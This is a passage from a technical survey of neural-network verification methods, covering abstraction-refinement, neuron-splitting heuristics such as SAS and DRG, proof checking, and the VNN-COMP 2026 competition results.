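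The standard way to find a minimal explanation starts with all the features and tries to free them one at a time. Each attempt is a verification query, so a 784-pixel image needs 784 of them. Bassan and colleagues run most of these queries on reduced networks:

1. Start with every feature in S and a rate of 10%.
2. Pick the next feature, let it vary together with those already freed, and build a reduced network for this query.
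3. If CORA proves that the class can't change, remove the feature from S and move on to the next one.
4. Otherwise, find a counterexample on the reduced network and run it through the original. If the class really changes, the feature has to stay in S.
5. If the counterexample is spurious, raise the rate by 10 percentage points and try the same feature again.

The counterexample determines whether the rate goes up, but not which neurons return. Because each freed feature makes later queries harder, the program keeps the higher rate for the next feature. It therefore raises the rate at most nine times in a search, while a single CEGAR-NN query can need hundreds of splits. However, one difficult feature early on could force all the remaining queries to use the full network. An appendix describes a version that moves to the next rate only when it can't free any more features at the current one.

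The experiments used 100 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. An explanation can contain at most 784 pixels for MNIST and 1,024 for the other two. The table gives the average time for a complete search, then the average explanation size when the program had to stop early.

| Images | Full search, original network | Full search, reduced networks | Time limit | Pixels in S at the limit, original | Pixels in S at the limit, reduced |
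|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 s | 122 s | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

The full searches were 36% to 56% faster. Stopping early is safe because every intermediate S already has the guarantee, even if it still contains unnecessary pixels. Anchors and SIS, two faster methods that rely on sampling, gave sufficient explanations for at most 25% of the images.

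Bassan and colleagues also ran the search at fixed rates, which helps separate the effect of refinement from that of reduction. On MNIST, the best fixed rate they tried, 50%, left 286 pixels at the time limit, compared with 204 when the program could raise the rate, so refinement clearly helped. On CIFAR-10, a fixed rate of 90% left 311 pixels, almost the same as the 308 with refinement, so nearly all the benefit came from reduction.

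The CIFAR-10 network uses ReLU, and its queries took about 0.9 seconds at every rate from 50% to 90%, probably because roughly half of its neurons are always inactive. The program removes these neurons at any tolerance, so a rate of 90% may produce much the same network as a rate of 50%. The other two networks use the sigmoid function. In separate tests with both functions, the method shortened explanations more for sigmoid networks on all three collections. On MNIST, it left 14% fewer pixels than the standard search for a ReLU network and 50% fewer for a sigmoid network, though the time limits differed.

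The saving did not grow with network size. On three CIFAR-10 networks of increasing size, the search was 29%, 25% and 29% faster. On a small language benchmark with few nonlinear neurons, the time fell only from 0.71 to 0.66 seconds.

The order in which the program tries the pixels clearly affects the size of the explanation. On MNIST, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the program tried pixels in order of the prediction's sensitivity to them, and 231 when it went through the image from start to finish. The times were similar, at 90 and 98 seconds. No experiment tested the order of neurons in the same way, or compared raising the rate with restoring neurons chosen from a counterexample, which is how ARVerifier refines after its similarity-based merging.

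The final explanation is certain to be minimal only if the backend can settle every query on the original network. Zonotopes usually over-approximate the output, so even at a rate of 100%, CORA may neither prove a query nor find a real counterexample. If the program then keeps the pixel, the explanation's guarantee still holds, but the explanation may be larger than necessary.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

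A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation, as the wrong UNSAT answers in the CLEVEREST experiments showed. A counterexample makes a SAT answer easy to check, but an UNSAT answer needs a proof that a separate, simpler program can verify. These proofs can be enormous. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens the proofs that a verifier produces. Elboher and colleagues propose making them smaller from the start by proving the property on an abstract network.

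That proof carries over to N only if the abstract network N̄ really is an over-approximation, so the full proof has two parts:

- a proof that ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT;
- a proof that if ⟨N̄, P, Q⟩ is UNSAT, so is ⟨N, P, Q⟩.

Marabou can already produce proofs of the kind needed for N̄. Each proof is a tree that follows the case splits and shows that no branch contains a violation. A smaller network should need fewer splits, which should make the tree smaller.

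The proof about the abstraction follows CORA's construction one layer at a time. It describes a chain of networks from N to N̄, in which each network's output set contains the previous one's. At each step, the checker confirms that the remaining weights match the original ones and that the new interval bias equals the deleted neurons' weights multiplied by their bounds. The checker needs only the original query and N̄, from which it can rebuild the networks in between. It doesn't need to choose buckets or search for a tolerance, and it can use exact arithmetic because speed matters less here. This proof has no case splits, so it should stay small compared with the tree.

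An example in the paper shows why such checks are worthwhile. Three deleted neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the interval bias should be [−0.55, −0.45]. The paper computes this correctly, but later gives Marabou the interval [−0.05, 0.45], which it had printed as the output range. That range is also wrong and should be [−0.25, 0.65]. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the original network outputs 0.2, but the network with the wrong bias can't output less than 0.6, so it no longer contains the original. A checker that recomputed the bias would reject it.

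When Elboher and colleagues published the proposal in 2025, CORA's reduction and Marabou's proof production existed only as separate tools. The paper specifies how to connect them and gives the rules for checking the abstraction, but leaves the implementation to future work. It reports no measurements of proof size, verification time or checking time, so it doesn't test the expected savings.

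## Refining loosened neurons: scores from 2025 and 2026

CORA and the merging systems speed up verification by removing neurons. Other verifiers keep every neuron and loosen the unstable ones by linear relaxation. If the relaxed network is too loose to prove the property, the verifier treats a few of these neurons exactly. Each exact neuron can double the work, so these verifiers also need a good way to choose which neurons to treat exactly first.

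### One neuron, loosened and split

Take a neuron v = ReLU(z) whose input z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Its linear relaxation is

v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ (z + 1)/2.

At z = 0 the true value is 0, but the relaxation allows anything up to 1/2. The error falls to 1/4 at z = ±0.5 and to 0 at z = ±1. For general bounds l and u, the largest error is −lu/(u − l), again at z = 0, and the area of the triangle is −lu/2.

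A split removes this error, because v = 0 where z is at most 0 and v = z where z is at least 0. The verifier must then solve two queries instead of one.

Whether a split helps depends on the neuron. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

v₁ = ReLU(x),  v₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5),  y = v₁ − 4v₂.

The output y rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and then falls. Suppose the query is whether y can exceed 0.6. At x = 0.5 the relaxation lets v₁ reach 0.75, which makes the relaxed output 0.75, so the verifier returns a spurious counterexample. Splitting v₁ settles the query, because y is then at most 0 in one half and at most 0.5 in the other.

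Splitting v₂ leaves the error in v₁ unchanged, and the relaxed output still reaches 0.75. The split helps only if the program then recomputes the bounds of v₁. Where v₂ is inactive, x is at most 0.5, so the range of v₁'s input shrinks to [−1, 0.5] and the relaxed output can't exceed 0.5. Where v₂ is active, v₁ is always active too, and the output again can't exceed 0.5.

As in the CEGAR loop, the choice of which neuron to split doesn't affect soundness, because the two halves together cover every input. A poor choice slows verification, and if the program has a limit on time or splits, it can also make the program return "unknown" for a provable property.

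### Branch and bound as refinement

Verifiers that repeatedly split neurons use a search called *branch and bound*. They compute new bounds after each split and close a branch when the bounds settle the query for that branch. In a toy example from *Learning to Split* (2025), splitting one neuron closes a branch immediately, while splitting another leaves both open.

This is close to the CEGAR loop. The algorithm in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) even checks the counterexample first and splits only if it is spurious. The main difference from CEGAR-NN is how much work a bad choice adds. In CEGAR-NN, splitting the wrong merged neuron adds one neuron to a single network. In branch and bound, a useless split replaces one query with two that are each about as hard, and k levels of splits can create 2ᵏ queries, so the order of splits should matter more.

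The usual baselines are two existing rules, BaBSR and FSB, neither of which uses a counterexample. BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound, and splits the one with the highest estimate. FSB uses such estimates only to make a shortlist, then tries each split on the list and measures the result, much like LiNNA's look-ahead rule. According to *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), FSB is the best rule implemented in α,β-CROWN, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes it as that verifier's default.

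### A counterexample that didn't help

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether a counterexample improves the choice. Their tool, NeVer2, describes the possible values of a layer by *star sets*. A star set has a centre, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far a point can move along those directions. Relaxing a neuron adds inequalities to the set, and treating it exactly splits the set in two.

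NeVer2 already had a "mixed" method, which goes through the network layer by layer, compares the areas of the neurons' triangles, and makes one neuron in each layer exact. The new method first relaxes the whole network, then picks a random point from the unwanted part of the relaxed output and searches for an input whose real output is close to that point. If the input is not a real violation, the program uses it to measure each neuron's relevance by *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the output value backwards and divides it among the neurons according to their contributions.

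Demarchi and Guidotti tried two scores. The first multiplies a neuron's relevance by the area of its triangle, and the program makes the six highest-scoring neurons in the network exact. The second uses relevance as a weight in the mixed method's ranking, and the program refines one neuron in each of the six layers.

The experiment compared all three methods on nine ACAS Xu queries where the property holds but the relaxation alone couldn't prove it. Each method ran ten times on each query because the counterexamples are random. The mixed method proved all nine properties, in 10.4 seconds on average. The first new score succeeded in 58 of 90 runs and took 12.3 seconds, and the second succeeded in 55 and took 10.3. Both new scores failed every time on two of the queries.

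All three methods made six neurons exact and differed only in which six. The selection clearly mattered on these queries, and the older rule, which needs no counterexample, gave a better one.

Demarchi and Guidotti attribute this to the new scores going out of date. The program computes relevance and areas once, before it refines anything, but making an early neuron exact changes the ranges of later ones. The mixed method instead measures the areas in each layer after refining the layers before it. In the example above, splitting v₂ similarly cuts the area of v₁'s triangle from 1/2 to 1/4 in one half and to zero in the other, but a list made beforehand would still give 1/2. The program also refined only once, so it never used a second counterexample to correct a poor first choice.

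The paper's printed algorithm reports a violation as soon as the search finds a point that is an allowed input. As the paper's text says, the program must also check that the point's real output is unwanted. An error in this check could make the method unsound by producing a false SAT answer, whereas a bad score can't.

Star sets are still used for this kind of refinement. The bachelor's thesis *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) presents a complete method based on them.

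### Scoring neurons by the relaxed solution

Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, choose neurons from the solution of the relaxed problem. They don't split the selected neurons themselves but encode them exactly for a solver that handles *mixed-integer linear programs*, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. For a neuron with bounds l and u, the encoding adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

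v ≥ 0,  v ≥ z,  v ≤ u·a,  v ≤ z − l(1 − a).

With bounds −1 and 1, setting a = 0 forces v = 0, and setting a = 1 forces v = z. If a can take any value from 0 to 1, the constraints describe the same triangle as before. For example, a = 1/2 allows v = 1/2 at z = 0. The program can therefore make a neuron exact by requiring its a to be a whole number. With K such variables, the solver considers at most 2ᴷ combinations.

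The program computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, and chooses a separate small set of exact neurons for each one. Tighter bounds in one layer give smaller triangles in the next. To find an upper bound for a neuron q, it first relaxes everything before q and solves a single linear program. The solution gives each earlier neuron b an input z_b and an output v_b. If b is in the layer directly before q, its solution-aware score (SAS) is

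SAS(b) = w(b, q)·(v_b − ReLU(z_b)).

This score is the part of q's maximum that comes from b having a value the real ReLU wouldn't give. In the two-neuron example, the relaxed solution is x = 0.5, with v₁ = 0.75 and v₂ = 0. The score of v₁ is 1·(0.75 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the score of v₂ is zero. Making v₁ exact lowers the maximum by the same 0.25.

An earlier rule by Huang and colleagues ranks neurons by |w(b, q)|·(u − l). It gives v₁ a score of 2 and v₂ a score of 8, so the program would choose v₂ and gain nothing. A neuron with a negative weight to q never has an error in the relaxed solution, because the solver gives it the lowest allowed value, which is the true one.

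For a neuron a two layers before q, the program follows the correction through the layer between them:

1. It corrects a's output by Δv_a = ReLU(z_a) − v_a.
2. The input of each neuron b in the next layer changes by Δz_b = w(a, b)·Δv_a.
3. If w(b, q) is positive, b's output changes by Δv_b = Δz_b·u_b/(u_b − l_b), because it moves along the upper edge of the triangle. If w(b, q) is negative, b's output follows the ReLU, so Δv_b = max(Δz_b, −z_b) when z_b ≥ 0 and max(0, z_b + Δz_b) when z_b < 0.
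4. The score is SAS(a) = −Σ_b w(b, q)·Δv_b.

The third step is the main improvement over BaBSR and FSB, whose formulas Liao and colleagues adapted as "global" scores. A global score doesn't use the relaxed solution, so a neuron's score doesn't depend on whether the neurons it feeds are active in that solution. Suppose a feeds b and b feeds q, each with weight −1, and a and b both have bounds −1 and 1. The global score of a is always 1/4. If z_a is 0 in the solution, making a exact raises b's input by 1/2. If b is active, its output rises by 1/2 and the bound on q improves by 1/2, twice the global score. If b is far enough below zero to stay inactive, the bound doesn't improve.

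Liao and colleagues prove that the improvement from making a single neuron a exact is never negative and never more than SAS(a). The four steps turn the relaxed solution into one that satisfies every constraint with neuron a exact, and this lowers q by SAS(a). The new maximum is at least the value of q at this solution, so it can't fall by more than SAS(a). Making only a neuron with a score of zero exact therefore brings no improvement. Making that neuron exact may still help once the program has made other neurons exact, because the relaxed solution then changes.

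### Why six times fewer variables are enough

Liao and colleagues compared the scores on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 images with 16,634 ReLUs. They let each method choose up to 30 exact neurons and measured the average width of the bounds in the fourth layer. SAS gave the tightest bounds, followed by the global score, Huang's rule and a random choice. Four neurons chosen by SAS gave bounds as tight as 24 chosen by Huang's rule, which is the reported sixfold reduction. Ten chosen by SAS matched 22 chosen by the global score.

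The sixfold figure partly reflects a weak baseline, since Huang's rule considers only the layer directly before q. The factor of about two over the global score is a better estimate of what the relaxed solution adds. The gain in time is smaller still, because many of the neurons that the global score selects are irrelevant, and Liao and colleagues found that these add little to the solver's running time. Random choice still did clearly worst, whereas the data-based scores of CNN-ABS were not convincingly better than random choice. The detailed results come from one image, although a second showed a similar pattern.

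Another test changed only the order in which the solver branched on the selected neurons. Although SAS was the best score for selecting neurons, ordering by it gave the worst results. With 45 neurons, all three orders produced equally good bounds, but the solver's own order took 252 seconds, a fixed order by global score took 251, and a fixed order by SAS took 448. With 55 neurons, the SAS order took 971 seconds and gave a looser bound than the global order, which took 270 seconds. Liao and colleagues explain that SAS describes the network at one point, so its ranking is accurate for only one branch of the search.

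Choosing a small set works because the benefit of each additional exact neuron falls quickly. The table shows the bounds for a layer of a small MNIST network as the number of exact neurons grows.

| Exact neurons | Average width of the bounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 2.6 s |
| 10 | 1.37 | 22.5 s |
| 20 | 1.15 | 42.1 s |
| 29 | 1.00 | 373 s |
| 116 (all) | 0.90 | 3,300 s |

The first 20 neurons bring about 70% of the possible improvement in just over 1% of the time needed for all 116.

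### The fall in undecided images

The complete verifier Hybrid MILP runs α,β-CROWN for 10 or 30 seconds, then uses the new method only on images that are still undecided. The next table gives the percentage of 100 images that each method could neither verify nor refute, and the average time per image. Refined β-CROWN, the middle method in the table, computes precise bounds for as many early neurons as it can by encoding every ReLU exactly, then runs branch and bound.

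| Network | α,β-CROWN, 2,000 s limit | Refined β-CROWN | Hybrid MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 50%; 1,026 s | 13%; 92 s | 13%; 46 s |
| MNIST, 5 × 200 | 46%; 930 s | 9%; 80 s | 8%; 71 s |
| MNIST, 8 × 100 | 58%; 1,163 s | 21%; 102 s | 15%; 61 s |
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 54%; 1,083 s | 16%; 83 s | 8%; 78 s |
| MNIST, 6 × 500 | 50%; 1,002 s | – | 10%; 402 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 20%; 373 s | – | 11%; 417 s |

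Only part of the fall from between 20% and 58% to between 8% and 15% can come from SAS. On the four smaller networks, Refined β-CROWN achieves most of the same reduction without such a score, so the main benefit there seems to come from precise bounds on hidden neurons. SAS makes those bounds practical to compute. It halves the time on the smallest network, halves the undecided share on the 8 × 200 network, and lets the method run on two networks that were too large for Refined β-CROWN. Liao and colleagues didn't run Hybrid MILP on these images with a global or random choice of neurons, which would have measured the score's contribution directly.

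These networks were also chosen to be hard to verify. On a much larger network trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN decided every image in about two seconds, so better selection could not have helped.

### Measuring the error at the counterexample

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) adds a counterexample-based score, the *directional relaxation gap* (DRG), to α,β-CROWN's branch and bound. The program computes a new counterexample in every branch, so the scores don't go out of date as they did in NeVer2.

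The verifier works with a margin m(x), which is positive when the property holds at x. It passes linear bounds back through the network until it has

m(x) ≥ g·x + h,

where g and h are constants for the current branch. The right-hand side is smallest at a corner of the input range, which takes the lower limit of each input with a positive coefficient in g and the upper limit of each input with a negative one. If the value at this corner x* is positive, the branch is proved. Otherwise the program runs the original network on x*. If the real margin is positive, x* is spurious, and the program scores the unstable neurons.

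Let A be the coefficient of a neuron's output in the bound on the margin, and z* its input at x*. The score is

|A|·(upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)) if A < 0, and 0 otherwise.

The first factor measures how strongly the neuron affects the bound, and the second measures how wrong its relaxation is at this point. Neurons with positive A get a score of zero because the bound uses the lower edge of their relaxation. α,β-CROWN represents that edge by a line v ≥ αz and adjusts the slope α itself. For a neuron with bounds −1 and 1, α = 0 makes the line exact for negative z, and α = 1 makes it exact for positive z. The upper line stays at (z + 1)/2 until a split changes the bounds.

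Li and colleagues illustrate the idea with two neurons of equal weight. The first has bounds of −2 and 18. Its input at x* is 8, where its upper line is at 9, an error of 1. The second has bounds of −4 and 4. Its input at x* is 0, where its upper line is at 2, an error of 2. A rule that picks the neuron with the widest range would split the first, although the second contributes twice as much error.

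In this example, width and triangle area would both select the first neuron, while DRG selects the second. The triangle's area is 18 for the first neuron and 8 for the second. BaBSR would make the same choice as DRG because, with equal weights and no biases, its score is proportional to the error at z = 0, which is 1.8 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

### The bound's coefficients or the network's gradient

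Li and colleagues give three reasons for using A instead of a natural alternative, the gradient of the original network at x*, which measures how much each neuron affects the real output. First, A describes a neuron's influence in the relaxation, which is what the program is meant to repair. Second, the gradient is zero for any neuron that is inactive at x*, even if its relaxation is loose. A neuron with bounds −1 and 1 and input −0.2, for example, outputs 0, but its relaxation allows 0.4. Third, the verifier already calculates A when it computes the bound, whereas the gradient requires an extra pass through the network.

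Replacing A with the gradient raised the average number of branches from 8 to 310,939 on a deep CIFAR-10 network and from 52,884 to 695,209 on a wide one.

Most of DRG's advantage over the gradient version comes from using the right coefficients, and less comes from using the counterexample. When Li and colleagues measured the relaxation error at the centre of the range instead of at x*, the number of branches rose from 8 to 11 for the deep network and from 52,884 to 79,847 for the wide one.

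Choosing x* by its formula may limit how useful the counterexample is. In the two-neuron example with x between −1 and 1, the formula always picks a corner of the input range, −1 or 1, whatever α is. The relaxation of v₁ is exact at both points, so v₁ scores zero, although splitting it would settle the query. SAS uses the solution at x = 0.5, where the relaxation has an error. The problem is probably milder for images, which have hundreds of inputs, because a corner of the input range rarely pushes a neuron to the end of its own range. Li and colleagues considered finding an exact minimum by linear programming but rejected it as too slow for a verifier that processes thousands of branches in parallel.

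### DRG against BaBSR and FSB

The main comparison used three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. Each cell gives the average number of branches and the average time per query.

| Network | BaBSR | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1,699; 9.80 s | 8; 7.07 s | 6; 10.27 s |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 33,533; 25.18 s | 52,884; 30.90 s | 19,768; 19.61 s |
| CIFAR-10, base | 63,474; 40.66 s | 48,757; 29.37 s | 34,936; 26.11 s |
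| MNIST | 911; 8.53 s | 996; 9.64 s | 651; 8.40 s |

DRG beat BaBSR on two networks and lost on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and the least time on three. Li and colleagues include FSB only as a reference because it tries out splits before choosing one. But α,β-CROWN uses FSB by default, so FSB is the more relevant comparison for anyone deciding whether to switch.

DRG's median time was lower than FSB's on every network, for example 3.04 seconds against 3.43 on the wide one. DRG thus seems to suit easy queries, where FSB's trials take more time than they save, while a few hard queries need so many branches that they dominate the averages. Even the most striking result, 8 branches against 1,699, comes from a network where the median query needed only 0 or 1 branches.

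Li and colleagues also tested a version that counts errors on the lower edge as well. On the base-network queries that both it and DRG solved, it needed 43,855 branches on average, compared with 578 for DRG. This supports leaving the lower edge to α,β-CROWN's optimisation. It also means that the best score depends on the verifier, because leaving those errors out could make the score worse if the lower edge were fixed. The study didn't test a random order.

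### Shapley attributions across time steps

A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and feeds its hidden neurons' values back in at the next step. The verifier treats each neuron at each time step as a separate neuron, and an error at an early step can grow through later steps. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong rank these neurons by Shapley attributions.

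The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are hidden neurons and the payoff f is the network's score for the correct class. One adds the neurons in some order, switching each from a baseline value to its actual value, and records how much the payoff changes. A neuron's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For n neurons this is

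φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!]·[f(S with i) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of neurons that doesn't contain i. Suppose that f = max(a, b), the actual values are a = 3 and b = 1, and both baselines are 0. If a comes first, it contributes 3 and b contributes nothing. If b comes first, it contributes 1 and a contributes 2. The Shapley values are therefore 2.5 and 0.5.

The number of sets doubles with each added neuron, so Lin and Hong use a gradient-based approximation. Such methods multiply the change in a neuron's value by the payoff's gradient, averaged over points between the baseline and the actual values. In the example, the gradient along this path depends only on a, so the attributions are 3 and 0, which still add up to the total payoff of 3 but divide it differently. The experiments take their baselines from randomly perturbed inputs, so repeated runs can give different rankings.

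The program ranks all unstable neurons by the size of their attribution and keeps a chosen share, the top five in the experiments. It then splits these from the earliest time step to the latest, because a split tightens the bounds at every later step. After each split, it recomputes those bounds and stops if both branches are proved. It allows at most 31 refinements, the number of splits in a full tree five levels deep. The answers are sound for any ranking, but the limit makes the method incomplete.

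The attribution measures a neuron's importance to the real network, not the error in its relaxation. A neuron with bounds −0.001 and 5 can have a large attribution, yet splitting it removes an error of at most about 0.001. The payoff is also only the correct class's score, while the proof depends on that class's margin over the others. A neuron that raises all the scores equally would rank highly without affecting the margin. DRG includes both the error and the effect on the margin, and Lin and Hong could have computed a similar score from the bounds they already had.

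### What the recurrent networks gained

Lin and Hong tested 50 samples for each network. They increased the allowed perturbation in steps of 0.001 until the relaxation alone failed to prove robustness, then checked whether refinement could prove it at that size. A success shows that refinement extended the guarantee by at least one step, which may be a small gain.

For ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 images cut into 8 steps, refinement succeeded in 114 of 190 cases across four network widths. With 32 steps, it succeeded in 51 of 200. On digits recorded as pen strokes, it succeeded in 58 of 200 cases with 30 steps and 25 of 200 with 45. Longer sequences contain more relaxed neurons, so a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error.

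The method also helped in every test on small LSTMs, recurrent networks whose gates use smooth activation functions. Splitting can't make these functions linear, so the program picks the split point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines. The success rate ranged from 8 of 50 cases to 14 of 16.

Refinement slowed verification in every setting, and more so for tanh networks, because the program has to fit new lines around the curve in every branch. Computing the attributions took more time for longer sequences, but the program does this only once per sample, and most of the extra time went into checking branches. Because the program doesn't recompute the attributions, the ranking can go out of date after the first split, which is how Demarchi and Guidotti explained their own result.

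Some of the gain might be possible without splitting. Lin and Hong start from a relaxation in which the lower and upper lines of an unstable ReLU have the same slope. If the input z is between −1 and 1, the output can lie anywhere between z/2 and (z + 1)/2, a region with twice the area of the triangle relaxation. An adjustable lower slope, like the one in α,β-CROWN, would remove part of this error before the first split.

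Lin and Hong compared refinement only with no refinement. They didn't try splitting random neurons, the neurons with the widest ranges or the earliest unstable neurons, so their results show that splitting helps but not that Shapley attributions are a good way to choose which neurons to split.

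## How these methods compare with the leading verifiers

Most of the speed-ups in the previous sections are measured against the backend that the abstraction method wraps, or against an earlier abstraction method. CEGAR-NN and CNN-ABS were compared with plain Marabou, NARv with Marabou and Planet, and CEGARETTE, AR⁴ and CLEVEREST only with CEGAR-NN. A method can be much faster than a slow tool and still be slower than a better verifier running on its own. NARv's gains almost disappeared when VeriNet was the backend.

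The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the best guide to what the leading verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances in total, each a single verification query with its own time limit.

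### Rules and scoring

The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chose one of three machines. One had 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), and the other two each had fewer virtual processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools used a GPU. The people who proposed a benchmark also set its time limits, which normally total at most six hours.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, earned none for a timeout or an "unknown", and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100, making the highest possible total 2,400.

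These rules gave no bonus for speed, so solving a query faster improved the score only if the query would otherwise have timed out. That would suit a method like ARVerifier, which solved more hard queries but was slower on the easy ones.

Participants voted on which benchmarks to include, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. This probably didn't decide the result, because α,β-CROWN also had or shared the top score on the other 17.

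### The 2026 ranking

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | linear bounds, branch and bound |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | zonotopes, branch and bound |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | abstraction with learning from failed branches |
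| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | star sets, from coarse to exact |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | zonotopes, splitting of inputs and neurons |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | linear bounds, branch and bound |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | star sets, zonotopes |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | an attack, then linear bounds without splitting |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | bounds, branch and bound |
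| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | star sets at several levels of precision |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | sampling and optimisation |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | an attack, interval bounds, splitting of inputs |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly by combining known techniques.

CORA also came sixth in the smaller extended track. A year earlier, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) listed it fourth of seven. Marabou didn't enter in either year, although its team contributed a benchmark. CEGAR-NN, CNN-ABS, NARv and ARVerifier didn't enter either, so the competition results don't show how any of these tools would have done.

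### Shrinking the network or splitting it

None of the 13 tools is described as replacing the network with a smaller one before checking it. Most of them relax the activation functions, then split neurons or input ranges when the bounds are too weak. NNV comes closest to the abstraction-refinement loop. It starts with a relaxed analysis, moves to a tighter one if the proof fails, and finishes with an exact analysis where it can. nnenum is also described as using several levels of abstraction, but these are different ways of representing sets of values and don't shrink the network.

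According to Elboher and colleagues, the CORA toolbox can replace a network with a smaller abstract one and refine it. The description of CORA's competition entry covers splitting and a procedure that narrows down the set of unsafe inputs, but not this reduction, so its sixth place doesn't measure how well the reduction method performs.

The descriptions are short, and a tool may drop some neurons, such as those that are always inactive, even if its developers didn't think this worth mentioning.

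α,β-CROWN does shrink something else. Its Clip-and-Verify extension, new in 2025, removes the parts of a branch's input range where no violation is possible and tightens the neuron bounds for what remains. According to the team's description in Kaulen and colleagues' report, this can cut the problem size and the running time by more than half when proving that a neural controller is stable.

### Results on familiar networks

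Three benchmarks resemble the tests in the abstraction-refinement papers. ACAS Xu has ten properties and 186 instances, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. ReluSplitter includes ACAS Xu and MNIST networks, some of them rewritten to have more unstable neurons while computing the same function. The CORA benchmark has fully connected networks for small images, with seven layers of 250 neurons, and allows about 30 seconds per instance.

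| Tool | ACAS Xu, of 186 | ReluSplitter, of 120 | CORA benchmark, of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 120 | 152 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 120 | 152 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 94 | 150 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 108 | 151 |
| CORA | 184 | – | 140 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 52 | 147 |

ACAS Xu is no longer a hard test for the leading tools. In the 2020 experiments, CEGAR-NN solved 58 of 90 ACAS Xu property queries with a 20-hour limit for each. Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove one threshold property on 41 of the networks. The first 45 instances in the competition's list probably test the same property, and PyRAT solved each in 1.1 to 2.8 seconds, not counting start-up. Newer hardware accounts for some of the difference, but a speed-up over Marabou on these networks is now weak evidence that a method is useful.

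SuperSimple, which its developer submitted as a deliberately basic reference point, shows how much a tool can solve without splitting. On the CORA benchmark it solved only five fewer instances than the winner, partly because 127 of the winner's 152 answers were violations, which a quick attack can often find. An abstraction method could therefore score well on CORA even if its refinement contributed nothing. On ACAS Xu, SuperSimple solved only half the instances, so that benchmark still tests refinement, even if it no longer distinguishes between the best tools.

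The networks in the competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000. The largest is VGGNet-16, an image classifier, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances, though some of these allow only a few pixels to change. A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved only 123 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. It also solved 38 of 60 robustness queries in a set chosen to include very hard ones. These unsolved instances leave room for a method that helps with hard queries.

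### Wrong answers

Eight tools received penalties:

| Tool | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts combine wrong answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't measure false proofs alone. Agate's developer attributes its penalties to a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers. If those 94 answers had counted as "unknown", it would have finished third instead of fourth.

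False proofs are harder to detect than false violations. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that causes it. If no tool finds such an input, a wrong UNSAT answer normally counts as correct. SobolBox, for example, returns UNSAT when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound, but the tool received credit for 204 of them.

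ACT's result on the vision transformers is also hard to interpret. The tool reported UNSAT for all 200 instances, 77 more than any other tool, and Ladner and colleagues don't explain why. The result could be a real advance, but the benchmark isn't enough to confirm it, because its proposers had removed the instances where an attack found a violation.

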